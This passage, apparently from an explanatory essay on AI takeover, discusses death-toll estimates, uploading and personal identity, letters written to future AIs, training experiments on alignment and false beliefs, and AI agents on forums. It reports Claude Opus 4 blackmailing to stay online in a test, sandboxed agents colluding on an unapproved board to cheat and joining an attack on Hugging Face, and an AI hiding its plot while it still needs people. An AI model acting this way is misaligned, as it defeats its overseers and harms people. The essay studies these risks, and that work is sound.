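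People could also die in the takeover itself. An AI only a little stronger than humanity might release a virus to stop people fighting back, while one that could gather power quietly, like the AIs in AI 2027, might gain nothing by killing anyone early on. If the AI's expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He also gives a 4% chance that the AI causes extinction because it wants people dead, or wants to do something to them that amounts to killing them.

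Altogether he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

So about half of all people would die on average, given a takeover.

In a later comment he was a bit less optimistic. He gave a 35% chance that the AI would itself care enough to use more than one ten-billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would give it enough reason to do so, provided the AI cared about trading with minds it could never meet and nobody offered more in trade for a different outcome. If those chances were independent and the conditions held, the chance of at least one motive would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%, close to his original 85%. But he agreed that they are correlated, and the conditions may not hold, so the figure implied by his assumptions should be lower. He also raised his estimate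 of the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity, or does something as bad to them, to about 35%.

These are one person's guesses, and no experiment supports the 85%. Greenblatt himself called the notes low-effort and regretted that the forum's editors featured them instead of something better. His reasoning is still useful because it shows which guesses matter. If the chance of a small motive were 20% instead of 85%, most people would probably die, however few resources it took to save them.

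Levin replied in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that outcomes in which about half of humanity dies are unlikely. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. Of those that kill anyone, about half kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share. He puts the expected death toll of a takeover at around 89% of humanity. His point about resistance seems right if people could still threaten the AI, but it is weaker if the AI has put everyone in shelters before anyone understands what is happening.

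In a reply to Greenblatt on Twitter, Soares said he expected any weak preferences an AI had about humans to be distorted, so people as they are now probably wouldn't be what best satisfied those preferences. He also doubted that the AI would be more likely than not to sell copies of us to aliens, and thought most versions of that scenario involved a step that most people would call death. But he was happy to acknowledge the possibility, and he and Greenblatt agree that humanity would lose control of its future either way.

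### Does caring slightly mean paying a little?

Greenblatt's estimate depends on what it means for an AI to care about us slightly. One commenter argued that he had the default backwards. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than filling 1% of the pantry with apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still prefer an extra galaxy to humans.

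Greenblatt answered that he would call this a slight preference rather than caring. He was thinking of an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources for us even after learning how much it had.

The two kinds of AI can treat us in opposite ways. Suppose that sparing humanity always uses up one ten-billionth of whatever the AI can reach, and that a galaxy has 100 billion stars. The first AI sets aside a fixed share, one billionth of its resources, for people. The second ranks its options, and it values humanity as much as a million stars:

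| | AI can reach 1 galaxy | AI can reach 10 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Price of sparing humanity | 10 stars | 100 billion stars |
| Most the fixed-share AI will pay | 100 stars, so it spares us | 1 trillion stars, so it spares us |
| Most the ranking AI will pay | 1 million stars, so it spares us | 1 million stars, so it kills us |

With one galaxy, the ranking AI would be willing to give up 10,000 times as much to spare us as the fixed-share AI would. It kills us after discovering the other galaxies because sparing us would then require giving up more than it is willing to, as that limit hasn't risen.

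Greenblatt thinks the fixed-share kind is fairly natural because people often behave this way. Even fairly committed utilitarians, who try to do the most good overall, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. His critics replied that this may be a quirk of human minds. One called it bonkers to expect a superintelligence to ignore how much it was giving up, since the same habit would damage its judgement elsewhere. Greenblatt said he wasn't assuming that, only that an advanced AI might care about more than the final arrangement of matter. Similarly, a person can refuse to rob a neighbour without believing that the neighbour is making the best use of the property.

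That is a good answer to the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't show that an AI would have such scruples. A paperclip maximiser has none, and while an AI trained on human writing might pick up some, the commenters who distrusted comparisons with humans had some reason to, since humans are the only known example of minds that behave this way.

The AI might also spend a fixed share on something other than keeping people alive. If tiny motives can decide what happens to Earth, the AI might have others that it could satisfy better without people, such as making the planet beautiful or saving its ecosystems. One commenter noted that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as well as humans would need far more resources to spare everyone. Another suggested that it might settle for an imitation of living people that took fewer resources, as someone who wants a pet may settle for a plush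 toy. In reply to the first worry, Greenblatt said that the AI could destroy Earth and still keep people alive somewhere else, which would satisfy a wish to keep humans but not a wish to keep whales in the sea.

### Would anyone pay for free people?

Even if the AI hoped to sell humanity, its customers might want scans. One commenter pointed out that an alien who cared about humans might prefer a pristine copy from the time of the takeover to descendants who had spent millions of years in a cramped shelter. Others might be "curious zookeepers" with a collector's interest in us. The AI wouldn't yet know which buyers existed when it decided what to do with us, so it would want the form of humanity it could sell to the most buyers. It could sell a set of scans to any number of customers, and a buyer who wanted live humans could start the scans up later.

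Greenblatt said he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something people considered about as bad as death. He expects most of the money to come from buyers who care what people want, and many people don't want to be uploaded. Keeping them physically alive wouldn't take much longer than scanning them, because the AI would have to round everyone up either way.

The commenter thought aliens' wishes were unlikely to match ours so neatly. Aliens might respect human choices about as much as people respect the choices of trees. A kind gardener wants a tree to flourish but doesn't ask its permission before moving it.

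Selling to the zookeepers gives the AI a reason to scan people, but not necessarily a reason to kill them. If it could scan people without harming them, it could sell the copies and leave the originals alone. But it would need a separate reason to keep the originals alive, and only buyers who insisted on living, willing people would give it one. If scanning destroyed the brain, the AI would have to choose between selling scans and keeping people alive, and the scans would appeal to more buyers.

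Another commenter noted that an AI storing scans for a customer who may never come has no need to run them. Greenblatt agreed that uploads that stay paused forever count as deaths, but replied that running some of them would take so few resources that any motive at all would probably be enough.

### Is an upload the same person?

Most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early 20th century have held some kind of psychological-continuity view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. On this view, a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs and other mental features in the right way. The main rival is the bodily or "brute-physical" view, on which a future being is you only if it has your body or is the same living organism.

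Derek Parfit argued in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters* (Parfit, 1976) that both sides should have asked about psychological continuity and connectedness, the relation worth caring about, instead of identity. If someone makes several copies of you, you can have this relation with several future people at once, even though two different people can't both be you. Unlike identity, it can also hold to a greater or lesser degree. Parfit concluded that identity only seems to matter because it usually comes with this relation.

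Suppose an AI destroys a midwife's brain while scanning it, then stores the scan in a vault and never runs it. She is dead on the bodily view because the organism is dead, and on the psychological view because no later being remembers her life or wants what she wanted. On Parfit's view, nothing that matters in survival remains, because no future experiences are connected with hers. Her memories still exist in the scan, just as a patient's memories exist under anaesthetic. But the patient has a working brain that can wake up, while the scan would need somebody to build a computer and run it.

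The views diverge if someone runs the scan a thousand years later. On the bodily view, the upload is someone new who mistakenly believes she is the midwife. On many psychological views, the midwife has returned, and Chalmers compares this with waking from a long coma. Some psychological theorists might disagree because they also require physical continuity. On Parfit's view, the upload has what the midwife had reason to care about, whether or not we say the upload is her.

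Chalmers finds the question puzzling and offers an argument on each side. In one, a machine scans Dave without harming him, leaving BioDave in his old body and DigiDave in a computer. It seems natural to say BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. But if DigiDave is only a copy while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave's brain could turn DigiDave into Dave. Closest-continuer theorists accept that it could, because they think a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to follow Parfit and say Dave survives in both.

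In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 54% of the professional philosophers who answered the question about mind uploading leaned towards calling it death and 27% towards survival. They were less pessimistic about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller's body out of new matter, with 40% for death and 35% for survival. Neither process keeps the original body, so the difference may be because some philosophers doubt that a computer could be conscious, though respondents weren't asked for reasons. About 44% favoured a psychological view of identity, so presumably many who hold that view don't expect to survive as software.

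*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that uploading can preserve a person only if identity is just a matter of psychological or physical patterns. Following Parfit, it argues that survival isn't what matters on that view, so the usual reason for wanting to upload disappears. Someone could still want their projects and attachments to continue in a mind like theirs, but an AI that granted this wish might not have saved them from death.

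### What would be left after a merger?

The best argument that a person could survive being moved into a machine relies on making the change gradually. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do exactly the same job. After one month he is surely still Dave. No later month seems to make the difference between life and death, so after 100 months, when the whole brain is silicon, he should still be Dave. Chalmers thinks Dave would stay conscious throughout. Otherwise his experience would have to vanish when a single tiny part changed, or fade while he went on insisting nothing was different.

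One objection is that survival comes in degrees, so each replacement kills Dave a little. Chalmers replies that the matter in our brains also changes over the years, and we don't usually think this is killing us. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading, but much less sure about being uploaded all at once.

Merging with a superintelligence could also happen gradually, but the new parts wouldn't do the same job as the old ones. Suppose each step replaces 1% of a person's current memories, habits and wishes with the AI's. About 37% of the originals would remain after 100 steps (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and about 0.004% after 1,000. The last version of the person would have almost nothing in common with the first, even though each version closely resembled the one before it.

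Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign of their mind if it happened gradually and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. On Parfit's view, direct psychological connections between the earlier and later person also matter, and almost none would remain after such a redesign. Ordinary life weakens these connections too, since an 80-year-old may remember little of being six. But she still has a life of her own and can want things that nobody else wants.

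amelia (2025), in *Closer to One*, takes a happier view of merging. This LessWrong user suggests that a superintelligence would do better to digitise people and merge with them than to kill them, since it would gain their memories instead of having to guess from what they chose to disclose. Ideally, people could choose whether to merge. The essay compares the result with our relationship to Neanderthals. Between 20 and 40% of their genome survives, scattered in small pieces among living humans, but amelia doesn't feel that an "inner Neanderthal" is trapped inside, and simply feels like "me".

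The comparison with Neanderthals may reassure the merged being, but it is bad news for the people who went into it. No Neanderthal is trapped inside us because we inherited only some of their genes and none of their plans. A merged AI could similarly remember the midwife's first delivery but have no wish to visit her daughter. If its other 8 billion sources and its own original goals outweighed everything she wanted, her wishes would never affect what it did, and it would be hard to say in what sense she was still alive.

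The AI could instead merge people by keeping each mind separate and letting them share memories. Each person would then be closer to an upload with unusually good access to other people's thoughts. If people knowingly chose to turn themselves into something very inhuman, Greenblatt wouldn't call it extinction, but if an AI did the same to them by force, he would call it death.

### Could survival be worse than death?

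An uploaded person depends completely on whoever controls the computer. She can't leave, and she may not be able to tell whether anyone has edited her memories. Whoever has her file can also copy it. A million copies, each running for a day, would live through about 2,700 years in total.

Uploaded people could suffer even if nobody meant to be cruel. A curious AI might replay a frightening afternoon a thousand times, or a buyer might alter copies to make them more entertaining. Greenblatt adds that someone could threaten to harm people to extort something from those who care about them, and that carrying out such threats would probably be worse for the victims than death. He thinks an active motive to kill people or do something comparably bad to them is unlikely, with about an 8% chance of affecting many people. But he also argues that running uploads would take so few resources that almost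 any motive would be enough, and this applies to bad motives too.

How much this matters depends partly on whether uploads are conscious. If only biological brains can be conscious, as some philosophers believe, nobody would survive or suffer in the computer. If Chalmers is right that a good enough copy of a brain's workings would be conscious, an upload could have a life worth living, but it could also be tortured. That danger matters even if the bodily view is right and the upload isn't the original person, because someone would still be suffering.

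One commenter on Greenblatt's notes expected many people to find this more frightening than ordinary death, particularly religious people who hope their souls will live on. Such people might reasonably refuse a scan if the AI gave them the choice. People it had already scanned would have no say in when it started their copies or how many it ran.

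## Can people influence a future AI by writing for it?

Some people want a say in what a future AI does, including what it does with them, so they have started writing for AI systems. In early 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen announced in a Bloomberg column that he now wrote for AI as well as about it. Kagan-Kans (2025), in The American Scholar's *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*, explains that writers used to compete to rank high in Google's results, and now want chatbots to give their work weight when answering millions of people. Cowen advises leaving out background that an AI already knows, and being nice to AIs in case they favour writers who praise them. He also suggests telling them what upsets you and what you treasure, so that later AI versions of you will be livelier.

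Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist known for his work on AI, hopes that people can influence future AIs by writing. He expects AIs to learn first from human text and later from material they generate themselves, so the early text could affect everything that follows. He calls writing a vote on the future of the "shoggoth", a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories whose name has become slang for an inscrutable AI. He also expects a superintelligence to re-create dead people from what they wrote, even if humanity has died out.

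Gwern's *Writing for LLMs So They Listen* advises writers to keep their pages free of login walls so that developers' software can copy them, and to avoid news and politics, which other people already cover to excess. Another photo of the Grand Canyon is unnecessary, but a photo of the wild donkeys that ambushed tourists for their lunch, and were rounded up and killed a month later, might be useful. Writers who quote a wrong answer should say it is wrong beforehand, because a model learns to predict text in order and would otherwise process the mistake before the correction. Gwern's ideal text is a farmer's account, in an African language almost absent from the web, of how he built a fence, what broke, and how his neighbours eventually agreed to help.

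### What could an essay add?

In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander, the blogger who criticised Musk's plan for a curious AI, has doubts about three reasons for writing for AIs: to teach them what the writer knows, to persuade them of what the writer believes, and to help them model the writer well enough to re-create him.

When Alexander asks GPT about a topic, it sometimes refers him to one of his own posts, and he is pleased if it sends the next thousand people there too. But he expects that in a few years AIs will be able to review the evidence and write an equally good summary themselves.

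Alexander's objection to trying to persuade a future AI is more fundamental. Suppose he publishes a good argument for atheism. AI companies will probably train their models to be neutral about religion, and that training will influence the models more than his essay does. If an AI shook off the training, it might adopt something like an average of everything people have written, which one essay would barely change after thousands of years of religious writing. Or it might think the question through for itself, and a superintelligence would soon get further than the essay did. The essay can make a difference only to an AI that recognises a good argument but wouldn't have found it alone. Alexander asks what theory of AI motivation would produce such an AI.

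Gwern's best answer is that an early AI could read the idea and pass it on. Kagan-Kans asks whether such influence would compound or fade. If each generation of AI passed on 110% of an essay's influence, the effect would be 2.6 times as large after ten generations. At 90%, about a third would be left. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below 100%. Adam Scholl, an alignment researcher, told Kagan-Kans that if AIs come to rely less on human ideas, people will have a "rather uninspiring amount of influence". Kagan-Kans thinks writing for AIs may still be the right thing to do, just as people vote without expecting to decide the election.

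Alexander has no practical objection to being re-created, but the idea gives him the creeps. When AIs imitate his style, they capture the quirks he hates most. He also doubts that his writing could identify one particular mind, since many people share opinions and a style. He does like the idea that an AI able to model him might move towards his values. But an AI would already need basic values such as fairness before it would consult simulated humans, and he doesn't think he should impose his other tastes on people in the year 3000. Even if the AI held a vote on some moral question, he suspects that a short list of opinions would do as well as a writing career.

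### What can only the writer supply?

Alexander's first two objections assume that the AI can get the same result without the writer. This seems right for a summary of published research or an argument for atheism, but not for an eyewitness account of what went wrong with a particular fence, which no AI could work out on its own. Gwern himself comes close to this view when he wonders whether people have anything left to write for AIs except unrecorded facts and the most obscure findings of specialists.

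Greenblatt noted that many people don't want to be uploaded. To respect their wishes, an AI would need to know who objected. It couldn't learn whether a particular midwife would refuse a scan by reasoning about midwives in general, but she could tell it in writing. Her statement could help an AI that already cared about her wishes, though it wouldn't give an AI a reason to care.

Texts that only one person could have written are rarely repeated across the web, so a model probably wouldn't memorise the farmer's story. A future AI could still find it in an archive. For someone with unusual facts to record, whether a copy survives therefore matters more than whether a model trains on it.

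### What do the open letters ask for?

A few people have written directly to future AIs. J. Storrs Hall opened a 2007 book with a letter urging them to keep their "primitive consciences", which would help them cooperate with each other. The artist George Widener uses numbers to make intricate pictures that he believes only a future AI will be able to solve. He hopes it will spare people who can entertain it.

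The most elaborate letter is *Message to Any Future AI*, the source of the cost calculations and the simulation argument discussed earlier. Turchin addresses it to a "Young AI", which has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous kind of AI because it lacks understanding and is under pressure from competitors. He expects it to read what humans have written about self-improving AI long before it reads about unrelated subjects such as flowers. He worries that much of this literature describes how an AI could trick its owners and seize power, and that an inexperienced AI might take this as advice.

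His letter combines five types of message:

- explanations of why obeying humans and leaving them alive would help the AI reach its own goals
- "Easter eggs", which are meant to make it doubt that its world is real
- "philosophical landmines", problems so hard that they might halt it forever
- an acausal deal in which humans, AIs and aliens all respect the values of those who created them
- practical uses for living people that are worth more than their atoms

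Turchin recommends that the AI not read about the landmines until it has acted on the first two types of message. An AI that ignored this advice would encounter them, as Turchin presumably intends.

He estimates that publishing the text raises humanity's chance of survival by something like 1%. If he means one percentage point, publishing it would save 80 million of today's 8 billion people on average. Even if his estimate is 1,000 times too high, it would still save 80,000 on average, so it could make sense to write such a letter while expecting it to fail.

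Choosing a Young AI as the reader partly answers Alexander, because an AI at that stage might understand an argument that it hadn't thought of. But it could change its mind as it improved. Someone who replied to a similar letter in the role of the AI made this point, saying it would keep humans around while it was unsure whether they were useful, but only until it had worked out its best strategy.

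In 2023, James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller wrote a letter asking a future superintelligence to spare humanity. Chakrabarti (2025) revised it as *Epistle to the successor*. Both versions assume that the AI neither loves nor hates us. They warn that somebody may have hidden code in the AI that will harm it if it attacks people, and suggest that it may have misunderstood its own goals. They also argue that sparing its creators would help to establish a norm that protects it from any AIs it creates. Chakrabarti extends the plea to the rest of life on Earth and hopes that the letter will end up in training data. He calls the attempt "quixotic" and admits that the AI probably knows the arguments already and can refute them.

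Another LessWrong user wrote a counter-letter advising the AI not to listen. It accepts some of the reasons for keeping humans, but says a few thousand would be enough, just as conserving sloths doesn't require a billion sloths. It argues that billions of free humans would eventually build a rival AI, so it recommends keeping people in a space habitat, where the AI could switch off the life support if they caused trouble. It dismisses the simulation argument as religion aimed at machines. Even if these arguments are all wrong, the counter-letter is on the same website as the original, so an AI that reads everything will read both.

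Humans would also plead for their lives whether or not their arguments were sound, so the plea is weak evidence. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 10% chance that sparing humanity would serve its goals. If people were certain to make this claim whether it was true or false, reading it should leave the probability at 10%. If an impartial adviser were nine times as likely to make the claim if it were true than if it were false, hearing it should raise the probability to 50%. Chakrabarti concedes that his letter may be a product of the human bias towards staying alive.

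An argument can be correct even when an interested party makes it. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so a letter might save an AI of roughly human ability some work, but a superintelligence would gain much less. Even a successful letter might not help people much. One commenter on the 2023 version worried that its arguments gave an AI reasons to keep humans alive but not to give them lives worth living.

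### Does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

Text can also influence a model without persuading it, because training on the text changes the model's weights. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online. Anthropic now blames this mainly on internet text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

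Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model received ordinary web text, and another received the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, based on AI 2027, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own.

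The researchers based some questions on articles, and wrote the synthetic documents about the same situations. They based the rest on textbooks and wrote no documents to match. The models chose the misaligned answer at these rates:

| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
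| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. The effect also persisted after post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. All four models went through the same post-training. Under the most favourable instructions, the model whose earlier training had included text about aligned AIs then chose the misaligned answer to 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs also ended up better than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when the earlier training included many examples of it.

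Tice and colleagues tested small models on multiple-choice questions and didn't give them the reasoning training that leading companies now use. The amount of text also matters to anyone hoping to have the same effect alone. The researchers added 5.5 billion tokens of documents, equivalent to 1.4 million essays of 3,000 words, though they got most of the benefit from half a billion tokens when they saved them for the last 1% of training. Alexander mentions publishing 5,000 related novels, which would come to about half a billion tokens at 80,000 words each. But a large model trains on trillions of tokens, so the novels would be a tiny fraction of its data, and only the developer could choose to save them for the end.

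Gwern had advised against fiction. He argued that models learn to keep it separate from facts, which is why they never suggest travelling by Floo Network, as wizards do in *Harry Potter*. He also thought that models would recognise the purpose of stories written to make them behave as described. In May 2026, however, Anthropic reported that training on stories about admirable AIs, and on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, improved the model's behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the stories. Gwern may still be right about stories that are only posted online, since Anthropic deliberately chose its stories and trained on them.

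### How easily does later training undo it?

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that a little contrary training can reverse the effect. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, either by following a charter that shares out the work fairly or by picking the cheapest crew. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of text about clerks who followed the charter. They then showed it 8,192 examples of the job in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

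The researchers repeated the experiment, but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the clerk chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it could still describe the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment, a model trained with rewards instead of examples sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning but still chose the cheaper crew. A future AI might likewise be able to quote Turchin's letter without acting on it.

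Baines and colleagues cite conflicting results from other research. The effects of such documents tended to disappear during training in reasoning in work at OpenAI, while some effects persisted through training with rewards in work at Anthropic. Their own experiments mostly used one run per condition. They also copied public methods, and they expect AI companies to have better ones.

Beliefs about facts can be harder to change. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on various false claims, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each. One claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and the model used it when writing code for a smart oven. The model usually kept its false beliefs when told that its recent training had included something false, and when another AI argued against them for four rounds. Giving a second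 model more time to think made almost no difference. That model wrote that 350°F was the common advice but still chose 450°F. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were much more fragile.

The researchers also tried putting the false claims in the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers, instead of training the model on them. The model used the claims but often abandoned them under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained to believe claims in the prompt, and even these models abandoned the claims when someone pushed back over several turns. An AI that only reads an open letter is in a similar position, so the letter would probably affect it less than one it had been trained on.

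### Would a superintelligence keep what it had learned this way?

The models in these experiments couldn't run their own tests or decide how to retrain themselves. A superintelligence could test a claim about baking by making two cakes and comparing them. It might also detect that a belief had been planted. Slocum and colleagues found that their synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, and they warn that a sufficiently intelligent model might use such clues to infer that a claim was false. So far, training on synthetic documents has worked at least as well on larger models and on models that know about the technique, but they say it is unclear whether this will hold for much more capable systems.

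A model might also stop applying what it had learned about ordinary AIs to itself. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a warning from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that misalignment could become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman, because human writing about superhuman AIs is much more negative. Stories about superintelligences that behave well might then help even if stories about polite assistants did not, provided stories still influenced the model.

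Goals are harder to revise than factual beliefs, because no experiment can show that a terminal goal is false. Like the cube-maker described earlier, an AI that valued human lives for their own sake would have a reason to protect that goal. Human writing could therefore have a lasting influence if it shaped an AI's terminal goals before the AI became able to change them. None of these experiments shows that writing can do this, because they measured answers and choices. A model can prefer the charter in thousands of cases without valuing it for its own sake.

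## Would it have any reason to talk with humans or use their forums?

An AI that valued conversation for its own sake would have a reason to talk with humans. Any other AI would talk with them only as a means to its other goals, and only if it expected to gain more than it gave up.

It could gain information, though it can read a forum without posting on it. It would need to ask only about things nobody had written down, such as how a midwife judges that a birth is going wrong. It could also ask people to work for it, get their consent to something they could otherwise block, or influence what they believe. How much these are worth depends on how much power it already has:

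| The AI's position | What it could gain by talking | What talking could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| It still depends on humans | Unwritten knowledge, labour, permission to do more, trust | Letting slip aims that would get it retrained or shut down |
| It is competing with humans | News of their plans, helpers, surrender without a fight, divided opponents | Giving away its own plans |
| It no longer needs humans | A few facts that no record contains | A tiny amount of computing |

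An AI that depends on humans has little choice but to talk to them. Chatbots earn money for their developers by answering questions, and a developer would soon replace one that stopped. People also run the power stations and chip factories that such an AI needs, so it has a reason to be helpful whatever its goals are.

Talking becomes riskier once the AI is plotting against its users. If each conversation had a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the plot, a million conversations would have about a 63% chance of exposing it. But a chatbot that suddenly went quiet would also look suspicious, so its safest course might be to continue having ordinary conversations.

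An AI that had replaced every human worker could send a message with almost no effort, but it might have nothing to ask for. As with keeping records, even a very weak motive would be enough, but the AI would not communicate without one.

### What do AI systems post on forums now?

Present AI systems depend on people, and most of what they post on forums is there because somebody told them to post it.

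In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts, so that the AI could tailor its argument.

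Users of the forum award a point to any comment that changes their mind. According to the researchers' draft paper, the AI's comments earned points three to six times as often as human comments did. The researchers dropped their plans to publish after Reddit threatened legal action and the moderators complained that nobody had agreed to take part, so the claimed effect was never peer reviewed. The draft also compares the AI with ordinary commenters, many of whom were probably not trying very hard.

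Moltbook, a forum that opened on 28 January 2026, seemed to show AIs talking for their own reasons. It was meant only for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with some independence. Within days, agents there had debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete in published manifestos. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity."

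Much of this turned out to be the work of people. The site claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran them all. The news site 404 Media reported that a flaw let people post as any agent. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to work out how much of the activity humans had prompted.

Moltbook's agents normally woke on a timer, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately makes the intervals less regular. Li measured this regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.3.

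Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3% as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1), with the rest in between. Li also traced six widespread topics, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

The method can misclassify agents. An owner could write all of an agent's posts and release them on a timer, and an agent could post irregularly because its computer kept crashing. Li found no significant link between an agent's timing and signs of human involvement in its text, such as advertising. Better evidence for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown of the site, after which owners had to log their agents in again and the agents with irregular timing returned first.

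Other researchers disagree about how to describe Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treats every participant as an AI, which is hard to reconcile with what Wiz and 404 Media found. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) is more careful. Its author noticed that agents often used the phrase "my human", which has no equivalent on ordinary social media, but couldn't verify that agents had written all the posts.

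Even an agent that posts without prompting may be following instructions. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners write files describing what their agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it discusses. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces one such file, in which the owner gives an agent "FULL autonomy" on Moltbook and then tells it that it is "better to engage than stay silent". If that agent posts every day, we can't conclude that it would have chosen to talk without the instruction.

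The agents also had few real conversations. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post instead of to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the second almost never commented on one of the first agent's posts.

Agents have also talked without anyone asking them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in sandboxes, computing environments meant to be sealed off from one another, began using a message board that nobody had approved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents used the board to help each other cheat on the test. The cheating led to an attack on Hugging Face, a company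 that hosts AI models, and about 700 of the agents joined it.

This is better evidence than Moltbook that an AI will start talking when it has something to gain. The agents had a task and messaged other agents to get help with it. They didn't write to people, who would probably have stopped them.

So AI systems post when someone tells them to, or when posting helps with another task. This is weak evidence of what an AI would do if it needed nothing from its readers. If anything, the message board suggests that a capable AI would talk mostly to other AIs, because they could do more for it than humans could.

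### How well could it persuade people?

An AI competing with humans for control might gain more from persuading them than from learning from them. It would need some people to trust it, others to work for it, and the rest to doubt that it was dangerous. The Zurich experiment can't show how good AI is at persuasion, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports controlled tests. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed almost 19,000 conversations.

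In their first three studies, people rated how much they agreed with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to increase their agreement, and rated it again. For comparison, others chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Agreement rose by the following amounts compared with that group:

| Persuader | Rise in agreement, in points |
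|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 to 14 |

The 56 human debaters, who included four world champions, had strong incentives to do well. They chose the policies themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, many of them practised against the AI with a tool that also showed what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their average score rose by 1 point, which could have been chance.

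The AI's main advantage was speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. An AI willing to mislead people could therefore add claims without checking them.

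A fourth study found that conversation also increased donations. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children afterward. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

The effects faded. The researchers contacted people from the policy studies five to ten months later, and the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the humans' effect. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later. If this holds outside experiments, an AI that relied on public support would have to keep talking to people for as long as it needed that support.

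These results measure how well AIs can persuade people, not whether they would choose to, because the researchers instructed them to do it. The participants were also willing to hear opposing views. People who knew that an AI was trying to take over might stop reading its messages, which gives it another reason to hide its aims while it still needs people to listen.

### Why don't we trade with ants?

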